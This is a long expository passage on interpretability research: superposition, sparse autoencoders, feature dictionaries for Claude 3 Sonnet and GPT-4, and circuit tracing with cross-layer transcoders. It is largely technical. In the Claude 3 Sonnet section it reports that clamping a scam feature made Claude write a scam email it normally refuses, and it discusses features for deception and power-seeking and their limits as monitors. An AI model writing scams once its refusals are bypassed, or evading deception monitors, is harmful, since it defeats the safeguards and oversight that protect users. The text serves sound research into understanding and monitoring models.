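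Elhage and colleagues wrote that the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might partly be a quirk of their toy model. Later work on larger versions partly supports that caution. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. They could predict the networks' behaviour well by treating the feature directions as nearly random and nearly at right angles, without assuming any polygons. Narrow networks ignored some features completely, even though all the features were statistically identical, but the share represented rose continuously to 100% as the networks widened. The width needed to represent every feature grew roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once, and only logarithmically with the total number of features. The shapes therefore appear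 mainly in small cases, but the link between sparsity and superposition also holds at larger scales.

### Computing with shared neurons

A real network has to compute with its features as well as store them. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues let features take negative values and trained a network to output the absolute value of each one. A simple method uses two ReLU neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network had 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 of them exactly with this method.

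When features were common, each neuron represented one feature and the network did not represent the rest. When features were active 1% of the time, neurons for the most important features still responded to only one feature each, while others responded to many. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic. In the mixed cases, many neurons responded strongly to one feature and weakly to several others, which resembles what researchers had seen in language models. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks might be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks".

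It remains unclear how well networks can compute in superposition. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes storage in superposition as increasingly well understood, but not computation. It says that until very recently nobody had a toy model that learned to compute in superposition through training rather than being designed by hand, which implies that the absolute-value network does not count. A candidate from 2025 also turned out not to compute in superposition. The paper argues that a network does learn to do so if training penalises the fourth power of each error instead of the square. Computation is the harder and more important half of the problem for interpretability, because circuits describe computation.

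### What the toy models established

The toy models showed that superposition can arise through ordinary training, and that researchers can work out when and why it does in a small enough network. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results before publication. The Redwood group also found that the boundaries between phases looked quite different with other activation functions, so the details don't carry over even between toy models.

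Elhage and colleagues built the conditions for superposition into their experiments: many sparse features of varying importance, and too few dimensions to give each feature its own. The results therefore did not show that large language models mostly work this way. The researchers could not check directly whether a real model's features meet these conditions, and could only point to observations that fit. In InceptionV1, for example, later layers have more polysemantic neurons, as the theory would predict if the complex things those layers detect are rarer than simple edges.

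Other explanations fit some of the same observations. Lecomte and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, found that polysemantic neurons can form even when there is room for every feature, because several features happen to start out closest to the same neuron and training leaves them there. Researchers have since found some representations in language models that are curves or span several dimensions, so a single direction does not always describe a feature correctly. In September 2026, Guo and colleagues still called superposition "a leading account", though other researchers were by then disputing how much of it there is in neurons.

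If superposition is common in large models, it is a serious obstacle to using interpretability for safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive its users, which would require ruling out every circuit that could produce such behaviour. They argued that this would take a complete list of the model's features. They proposed three ways to get one: train models without superposition, find the hidden feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or change the training just enough to make those directions easier to find.

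### Softmax linear units

Anthropic had already tried to train models with cleaner neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, published three months before the toy-models paper, changed the non-linear function in the MLP layers to

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Here x is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons. The softmax gives the largest inputs most of the weight, and the SoLU multiplies each input by its weight. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The SoLU therefore largely preserves a feature that relies on one neuron but greatly weakens a feature spread over many.

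This made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models then performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The researchers restored the performance by following the SoLU with a LayerNorm, which rescales a list of activations to a standard size. Three of them then judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on the text that activated a neuron most strongly, and counted the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of those activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

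The cleaner neurons let the researchers find features they could not find before, especially in the first MLP layer. For instance, one neuron responded to the word "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans.

The rescaling step also made it possible for features to stay spread over many neurons. The SoLU shrinks the activations of such a feature, but the LayerNorm can enlarge them again when nothing stronger is present. Elhage and colleagues found signs that this happened in their models. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts, but its weaker activations occurred on unrelated text much more often after the LayerNorm than before it. The new design therefore made some features easier to see but may have hidden others more than before.

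Performance fell when the SoLU suppressed features spread across neurons and recovered when the LayerNorm restored them. The researchers reasonably took this as circumstantial evidence for superposition, but they had originally added the LayerNorm because they thought it might improve training, and better training could explain part of the recovery. They also later became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability. A neuron's strongest activations may all have one meaning while its weaker ones have many, as in the absolute-value network, so a design that favors strong activations with a single meaning can raise the score without making neurons more interpretable overall.

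### Why researchers turned to extracting features after training

Elhage and colleagues had expected that superposition could be removed, but that removing it would hurt performance. In the toy models, a penalty on activations was enough to remove it, but the penalty raised the loss. The increase could be large in a language model, because so many of the features it represents are rare. A mixture-of-experts model might reduce this problem, because it runs only some blocks of its neurons on each input and can therefore have many more neurons for the same compute.

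A more basic problem is that neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report that Anthropic later trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This made superposition impossible, but many neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why using a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The data contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together, and each one determines the next token.

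If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts correctly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, so training will favour it. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not rid language models of polysemantic neurons entirely. The argument depends on the cross-entropy loss used to train language models. Under squared error, which researchers can use when they look for features after training, mixing features does not necessarily help.

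Extraction also had the practical advantage of leaving the original model unchanged, so researchers could study existing models and companies would not have to accept a worse product. Elhage and colleagues thought it would be hard to persuade companies to adopt a slightly worse architecture, since reaching the same performance could mean spending millions of dollars more on training.

Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from a small number of measurements, gave some reason to think that extraction could work. It shows that a long list of mostly zero values can often be recovered from a much shorter one. But these guarantees assume that the directions are known, as Shi and colleagues point out. In a trained model, researchers also have to find the directions, and a set of directions that reconstructs the activations accurately is not necessarily the one the model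 uses. They also don't know how many features to look for. Elhage and colleagues expected that researchers studying a large model might have to search activations from billions of tokens for at least a thousand times as many features as neurons.

Anthropic tried all three approaches before settling on sparse autoencoders, a fairly simple way to learn a dictionary of feature directions from a model's activations. Bricken and colleagues chose them partly because the method works on very large datasets. They also worried that more powerful methods might recover features that the model itself cannot access. A sparse autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should find roughly the features that such a layer could access.

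## 2023 to 2024: feature dictionaries, from a one-layer model to production models

A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to understand. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, though each is only a candidate feature. In less than a year, researchers extended the method from a one-layer transformer to GPT-4.

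### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the list of activations at one token. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates how active each feature is:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here w_i is a learned list of weights for feature i, and b_i is a learned bias that can keep the feature at zero unless the match is strong enough. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results:

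x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

The directions d_i, each of length one, are the dictionary. It usually has many more directions than x has entries. Training runs through billions of activations and adjusts the weights, biases and directions to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i.

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original activations and their reconstructions. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every unit of feature activation. λ sets the tradeoff between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. Training needs no labels, so researchers do not have to decide in advance which features to look for.

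A small example shows why the penalty helps find the right directions. Suppose one of the model's features points along (1, 0), and on some token x = (0.8, 0). A dictionary containing that direction needs only one feature, with an activation of 0.8. A dictionary containing the two diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) can also reconstruct x exactly, but it needs both features at an activation of 0.57, for a total of 1.13. The first dictionary has the lower penalty, so training favours it. This works only if the feature often occurs without others that would obscure its direction, so the method depends on features being sparse.

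The penalty also causes the autoencoder to underestimate its features' activations, a problem known as shrinkage. If λ is 0.2, reconstructing x exactly gives a loss of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Lowering the activation to 0.7 adds a reconstruction loss of 0.01 but cuts the penalty to 0.14, for a total of 0.15.

Two variants avoid this by replacing the penalty on activation size. TopK keeps the k largest encoder readings and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU leaves readings above a threshold θ unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The table shows what each rule does to the encoder's readings for four features on two tokens.

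| Rule | Readings 3.0, 0.4, 0.3, −1.2 | Readings 2.0, 1.8, 0.1, −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0 | 2.0, 1.8, 0.1, 0 |
| TopK with k = 1 | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with θ = 0.5 | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0, 1.8, 0, 0 |

ReLU lets through weak activations that may only be interference. TopK removes them but keeps the same number of features on every token, even though some tokens probably need more than others. JumpReLU lets the number vary, but its threshold θ is harder to train because a tiny change to it usually has no effect on the output.

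Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, compared several such rules at OpenAI. TopK gave the best reconstruction overall for a given number of active features, and its lead over ReLU grew with dictionary size. Correcting the shrunken activations after training closed only part of the gap, so shrinkage was not the only problem with the original design.

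### A dictionary for 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". In a one-layer model, each feature affects the output scores almost directly, so its effects are easy to check. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion examples of the neurons' activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and concentrated on one with 4,096.

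One of its features responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so researchers who looked only at neurons would have missed the feature.

Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Holding it at its highest observed value made the model produce Arabic script, even after a prompt listing the numbers 1 to 10. These tests are good evidence that the model uses the feature, because the autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on their effects on the output.

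The researchers chose this feature partly because Arabic script is easy to detect automatically. To find out how interpretable a typical feature was, one of them rated a sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The earlier test of SoLU models had considered only the strongest activations, so this one covered the full range of strengths. Bricken and colleagues regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the rater could not guess what the neuron represented.

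The sample was small and the only rater was a member of the team, but features also scored higher than neurons in an automated test. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature and then used it to judge which tokens the feature made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The gap was clear, but much smaller than the human ratings suggest.

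The dictionary might also have reflected patterns in the text, with little connection to what the model had learned. As a control, the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained another dictionary on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token, and the others were hard to interpret. The researchers also trained a second copy of the model from a different random starting point. The median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its counterpart in the second model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is some evidence for universality, though only between two models with the same design and training data.

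Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues worked independently on sparse autoencoders, also in response to the toy-models paper, and reported interpretable features in language models at about the same time. Bricken and colleagues were somewhat reassured that others had found such features in models with several layers.

### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries added new features and also divided features from smaller dictionaries into more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues called this division feature splitting. For example, their dictionary with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

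One of the three features responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 strings that decode into readable text, a distinction they had not expected the model to make. A linear probe could have confirmed this, but only after somebody had thought of it and collected labelled examples. The best argument for counting feature dictionaries as a qualitative advance is that they can reveal properties nobody had thought to look for.

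Splitting also makes it unclear how many features a model has. One of the larger dictionaries contained over a hundred features that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that models have some ideal full set of features, and that a small dictionary summarises it by merging similar features. In that case, the exact dictionary size would not matter much, and researchers could start with a coarse dictionary and use finer ones where they needed more detail.

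But a finer dictionary does not necessarily describe the model better. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary with infinitely many directions could reconstruct every list of activations perfectly, using one active feature for each, yet reveal nothing about the model's structure. Researchers therefore cannot use reconstruction or sparsity to decide when to stop splitting features.

### Thirty-four million features in Claude 3 Sonnet

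These earlier results did not show that the method would work on a large model. In May 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they had applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, which took less compute than using an MLP layer because the stream is smaller. Using the stream also helps when a feature is spread across several earlier layers.

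The researchers trained three dictionaries and counted a feature as dead if it never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. As in the one-layer model, the features were much easier to interpret than neurons. They also did not simply duplicate individual neurons. For 82% of the features in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3.

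The best-known feature was active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, even though the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest observed value, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. That value is far outside the feature's normal range, so the result is weak evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use.

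One feature for errors in computer code was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to other mistakes, such as dividing by zero. When the researchers held it at a high value, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they held it at a strongly negative value and gave the model faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the fault. Another feature was active on functions that add numbers. When the researchers held it on while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and said that the function returns a sum.

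These experiments show that particular features have the effects their descriptions predict. The researchers found it harder to measure how reliably a feature activates when its concept is present. This matters because someone who uses a feature to monitor for deception needs to know how often the model could deceive without activating it.

The dictionaries contained features for deception, flattery, power-seeking and scam emails. When the researchers held the scam feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude wrote a scam email it would normally have refused to write. They warned against reading too much into such features, because a model can recognise lies without telling them. They also left open whether dictionaries had a practical advantage over simpler methods, a question others tested in 2025.

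The features also gave a first look at intermediate steps in a production model. Given 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', Claude should assign a higher probability to "sad" than to "happy". The researchers estimated each feature's effect on this choice by multiplying its activation by how sensitive the output was to a small change along the feature's direction. This takes far less compute than removing features one at a time, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effects of removal. The two most important features represented sadness and a wish to be alone. The model had apparently begun to infer John's mood by its middle layer, but it was still using what he said.

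### Concepts without a feature

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But in their largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. To see which concepts were missing, they checked 100 to 200 examples in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common concepts nearly always had a feature, and rare ones usually did not.

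The threshold was similar in all four categories and depended on the size of the dictionary. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature if its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. With 12 million features in use, that is slightly less than once in every 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion features in use to have an even chance.

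A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But a user who searched the dictionary for New York City would find no feature for it, and a search for a rare concept that matters for safety could fail in the same way.

The researchers thought it quite likely that their dictionaries were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They estimated that using their method to find the features in every layer would take much more compute than training Claude had, and said the field would need far more efficient algorithms. This is a serious problem for the plan behind the toy-models paper, in which a complete list of features would let researchers rule out every circuit for deception.

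### GPT-4 and the scaling laws

A month later, Gao and colleagues reported a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, made by training a TopK autoencoder on 40 billion tokens of activations from a layer five sixths of the way through the model. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in their test runs died. They prevented most of this by initializing each feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. Only 7% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, so the 65% in Claude's largest dictionary was due to training technique rather than a limit of the approach.

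Both companies found that larger dictionaries and more compute reduced the loss smoothly, approximately following a power law, so researchers can use small runs to plan large ones. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active features, and that adding features reduced their error less. Larger models therefore take more work to cover, and current models are probably harder to cover than those of 2024.

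Good reconstruction does not guarantee useful features, so Gao and colleagues tried several other measures. They collected 61 properties that a good dictionary might be expected to contain, such as sentiment and the language of a text, and checked how well the best single feature tracked each one. Larger dictionaries generally did better. In GPT-2 small, removing one feature also had a fairly narrow effect on the output, equivalent by their measure of spread to changing the scores of 10–14% of tokens. The equivalent for removing a single entry of the residual stream was about 60%.

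Gao and colleagues were more sceptical of automated explanations. One feature from earlier work was active on the word "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" is far too broad, but it scores well on the usual test because the feature is active in some of the cases it covers. The problem gets worse as larger dictionaries produce more specific features. When they looked at random activations of GPT-4's features, instead of only the strongest ones, they found that many did not yet have a single clear meaning.

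Even so, by the middle of 2024 two companies had shown that sparse autoencoders work on production models and produce large numbers of interpretable features, which had been in doubt eight months earlier. These features covered far more of what a large model represents than any hand-traced circuit had.

### Dictionaries for outside researchers

Few researchers outside the large companies could afford to train dictionaries on this scale. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a free collection of JumpReLU autoencoders from Google DeepMind. The collection covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. It has separate dictionaries for the outputs of the attention heads, the outputs of the MLP layers and the residual stream. Most are for base models, which have not yet been trained as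 chatbots, but some are for a chatbot version of the 9-billion-parameter model, so that researchers can compare the two.

Google released a successor, Gemma Scope 2, in 2025. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it as covering the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and adding transcoders, which imitate what an MLP layer does with its input. These collections did more to let other groups do the research than to extend what it could find. Another group can test a published claim about a Gemma feature on the same dictionary, which is not possible for Claude 3 Sonnet.

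### Why reconstruction scores can flatter

When researchers replace a model's activations with a dictionary's reconstructions, they often compare the rise in loss with the damage from setting the same activations to zero:

share of loss recovered = 1 − (L_dictionary − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

Bricken and colleagues reported that their dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the loss, and that one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. They advised caution about these figures because they expected each further percentage point to take more features than the last.

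The figures are even harder to interpret for the residual stream of a large model, because zeroing the stream removes everything the model has computed so far, while zeroing an MLP layer removes only one part of the computation. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, the dictionary raises it to 3, and zeroing the stream raises it to 13. The share recovered is 1 − 1/11, or 91%. Yet a rise of one nat means the model typically gives the correct token only about 37% of the probability it gave before, which is a very large loss of quality.

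Gao and colleagues therefore preferred to measure the loss by the compute needed to train a model with the same loss, which for GPT-4 was 10% of the original training compute. By the usual measure, the same dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss.

In an online discussion after this result, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued that many people outside the field did not realise how poor the reconstructions were. He pointed out that an increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because improvements become harder to achieve as a model gets better. Reporting loss on a linear scale obscures this. Bushnaq knew of no dictionary that scored better than OpenAI's 10%, and guessed that most would score between 1% and 10%, or worse.

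Leo Gao basically agreed, and said that comparing with zeroed activations gives misleadingly large numbers. But he added that researchers want two things from a dictionary: reconstruction and explainability, meaning whether people can describe exactly when each feature is active. He saw progress as improving the trade-off between them. This seems right, since the model's own neurons reconstruct its activations perfectly but are very hard to explain.

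Calculating equivalent compute requires knowing how loss falls with compute for that kind of model, and few people outside the company that trained the model know this. The measure also doesn't show which abilities the altered model has lost. Participants in the discussion suggested giving altered models standard exams or simply talking to them, and one said researchers had done far too little of this.

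### The error that larger dictionaries leave

If the missing quality came only from features that were still too rare to find, larger dictionaries would eventually recover it. The scaling laws for GPT-4 suggest otherwise. For a dictionary with n features, k of them active at a time, Gao and colleagues fitted the share of variance left unexplained as

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

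The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on n. With 32 active features, the formula predicts that a dictionary of 131,072 features leaves about 42% of the variance unexplained. Extended to 16 million features, it predicts about 30%, of which 20 percentage points come from the second term and would remain at any dictionary size. Allowing 128 active features lowers this floor only to about 18%. The formula describes one method within the range the researchers tested, so a better method might have a lower floor.

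Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, and suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure besides sparse features. In the extreme case, the remainder would be plain noise and missing it would do no harm, but it could also include curved or multi-dimensional features. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* starts from this floor.

Experiments by Wes Gurnee, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* cites, are evidence against the harmless explanation, at least for the error as a whole. Gurnee compared dictionary reconstructions of small models' activations with versions of the activations that contained random errors of the same size. The dictionaries' errors changed the models' predictions more than the random ones did, so they were systematic and affected something the models use. A lower reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee a more faithful account.

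*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) addresses the gap by slightly adjusting the model, rather than the dictionary, so that the two work better together. The drawback is that the dictionary then describes a slightly different model from the one researchers set out to explain.

All these figures are for a single dictionary at a single layer. Tracing a circuit through features requires a dictionary or transcoder at every layer the circuit runs through. As Bushnaq warned, inserting several at once may degrade the model further, because each layer's input would then include errors from the layers before it.

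## March 2025: how circuit tracing works

A feature dictionary can show that a model represents Texas while it reads a sentence about Dallas, but not how that representation arose or whether the model used it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital. Or it might go straight from Dallas to Austin because the two cities often appear together in its training data, with the Texas features active merely because Dallas is in Texas. The same features could be active either way.

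*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described a method for telling such cases apart. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how much each feature contributed to other features and to the output on a single prompt. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and used the Dallas prompt as its introductory example.

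### From features to connections

Connections between features are hard to trace because they run through MLP layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) pointed out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a sparse autoencoder's feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own non-linear function. One feature's effect on another across the layer therefore depends on how all the other active features affect the same neurons.

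Researchers can still measure a feature's effect on a particular prompt by removing the feature, or estimate the effect from gradients. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) automatically found thousands of circuits made of features. They also made a classifier generalise better by removing the features that a person judged irrelevant to its task.

An effect measured on one prompt may not hold on another. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of researchers who find that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. The researchers still don't know whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

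Dunefsky and colleagues dealt with this by training transcoders, which others had proposed but not explored. A transcoder learns to imitate an entire MLP layer. If x is what the layer receives, the transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

and training reduces

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ z_i.

The only difference from a sparse autoencoder is that a transcoder predicts the layer's output. Its features can then stand in for the layer's neurons, so nothing non-linear lies between a feature in one layer and a feature in the next except attention and normalisation. If feature i writes along the direction d_i, and a later feature j reads the stream with the weights e_j, the direct contribution of i to j at the same token is

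z_i (d_i · e_j).

The dot product is the same for every prompt, and the activation z_i sets how much the connection matters on this one.

Researchers can also use the fixed weights to infer what a feature does before looking at example texts. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate it directly. The top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the feature evidently detects mainly Polish surnames. In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features. Tracing connections this way therefore did not seem to make features less interpretable, at least in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

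Training a separate transcoder for every layer still gives cluttered circuits. Once a model has computed "Texas", the information can stay in the residual stream for many layers, and each layer's dictionary may contain another feature for it. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed training one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on several layers together. In their illustration, two features combine to form a third and all three persist across layers, so separate dictionaries need 13 features where an ideal crosscoder needs three. They warned that the simpler causal picture probably differs from what happens in the model, and circuit tracing later had the same problem.

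### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues combined the two ideas. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x^ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ).

The transcoder then reconstructs the layer's MLP output, y^ℓ, from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

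ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

A feature has a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to, so a Texas feature in layer 3 can help to reconstruct the outputs of layers 3, 4, 5 and so on. Training adjusts all the layers together to reduce

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ a_i^ℓ).

Here ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ is the length of all of feature i's decoder directions joined into one vector, and c is a constant. The function tanh rises from zero and levels off at one, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. This makes the penalty closer to a count of active features and reduces the pressure to shrink activations. Without the decoder length, training could lower the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder directions very long.

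The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small 18-layer research model. The largest ones compare as follows.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features across all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features as the 18-layer model's and used more of them per token, but its error was nearly twice as large. Several of the main validation figures come from the 18-layer model, so they may overstate how well the method works on Haiku.

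Ameisen and colleagues estimated how long it would take to train cross-layer transcoders for two open models on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Their estimates were about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, for which they also assumed more features and more training text. Many university groups could manage the smaller job. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which introduces a free software library, reports training a cross-layer transcoder for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on eight H100s.

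### The replacement model and its local version

Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction gives a replacement model, in which the attention heads work as usual. Ameisen and colleagues ran it on short passages from a public collection of texts and checked whether its most likely next token matched the original model's. They used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which removed the easy cases. For the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder matched on 50% of the passages. (*Understanding AI from the Inside* cites the 50% without mentioning this restriction.) In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the AI company Goodfire later reported 59% token accuracy for a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features that it had trained on GPT-2 small.

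A model that often predicts a different word from the original model is a poor guide to how the original works. The predictions differ partly because errors compound across layers, as Bushnaq had warned, so later features receive activations unlike those they were trained on.

For each prompt they wanted to explain, Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a local replacement model:

1. They ran the original model on the prompt and recorded its attention patterns, meaning the weights A_ij that set how much each head takes from each token. They also recorded the numbers by which its normalisation steps divide.
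2. They froze both at the recorded values.
3. They added an error term to every reconstructed MLP output, equal to whatever the transcoder had missed. If an entry of the true output was 5.0 and the transcoder produced 4.2, the error term was 0.8.

The local model's activations and output now match the original's exactly, but the error terms guarantee this, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. They would match even if the transcoder had learned nothing, because the error terms would supply everything. The match also holds only for this prompt, because the missing part would not be 0.8 on another. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation may not hold farther away.

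Freezing the attention patterns and normalisation denominators makes the connections between features linear. Attention becomes a weighted sum with fixed weights, normalisation becomes division by a fixed number, and the residual stream only adds. The one remaining non-linearity is each feature's activation threshold.

### Drawing the graph

An attribution graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is the source's activation multiplied by its effective weight on the target:

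A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

The effective weight adds up every route from what s writes to what t reads, whether straight along the residual stream or through attention heads:

w_{s→t} = Σ_{ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t} (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

Here d_s^ℓ is the direction that s writes at layer ℓ, e_t is the list of weights t uses to read the stream, and the matrix J_ℓ describes how the frozen model carries information between them. Since everything is linear, a feature's total input before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges.

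Suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and an effective weight of 0.5 on a feature that makes the model output "Austin" (the numbers are invented). The edge between the two features is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a feature for naming capitals contributes 1.5 and an error term contributes 0.5, the total input to the "Austin" feature is 4, and half of it comes from the Texas feature. One backward pass through the frozen model gives all the edges into a target, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active features.

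Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which ones to keep, the researchers ignore the signs of the edges and scale each node's incoming edges so that they add up to one. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and one node's influence on another is the total strength of all the paths between them. If A is now the table of scaled edges, the table of influences is

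B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Pruning first keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, and then keeps the edges that carry about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoffs are arbitrary.

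In the last step, researchers manually label each feature by looking at texts that activate it, then group features with similar roles into supernodes. Grouping is needed because large dictionaries split concepts into many narrow features. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the kinds of group they needed. The groups therefore depend partly on judgement. For example, one supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

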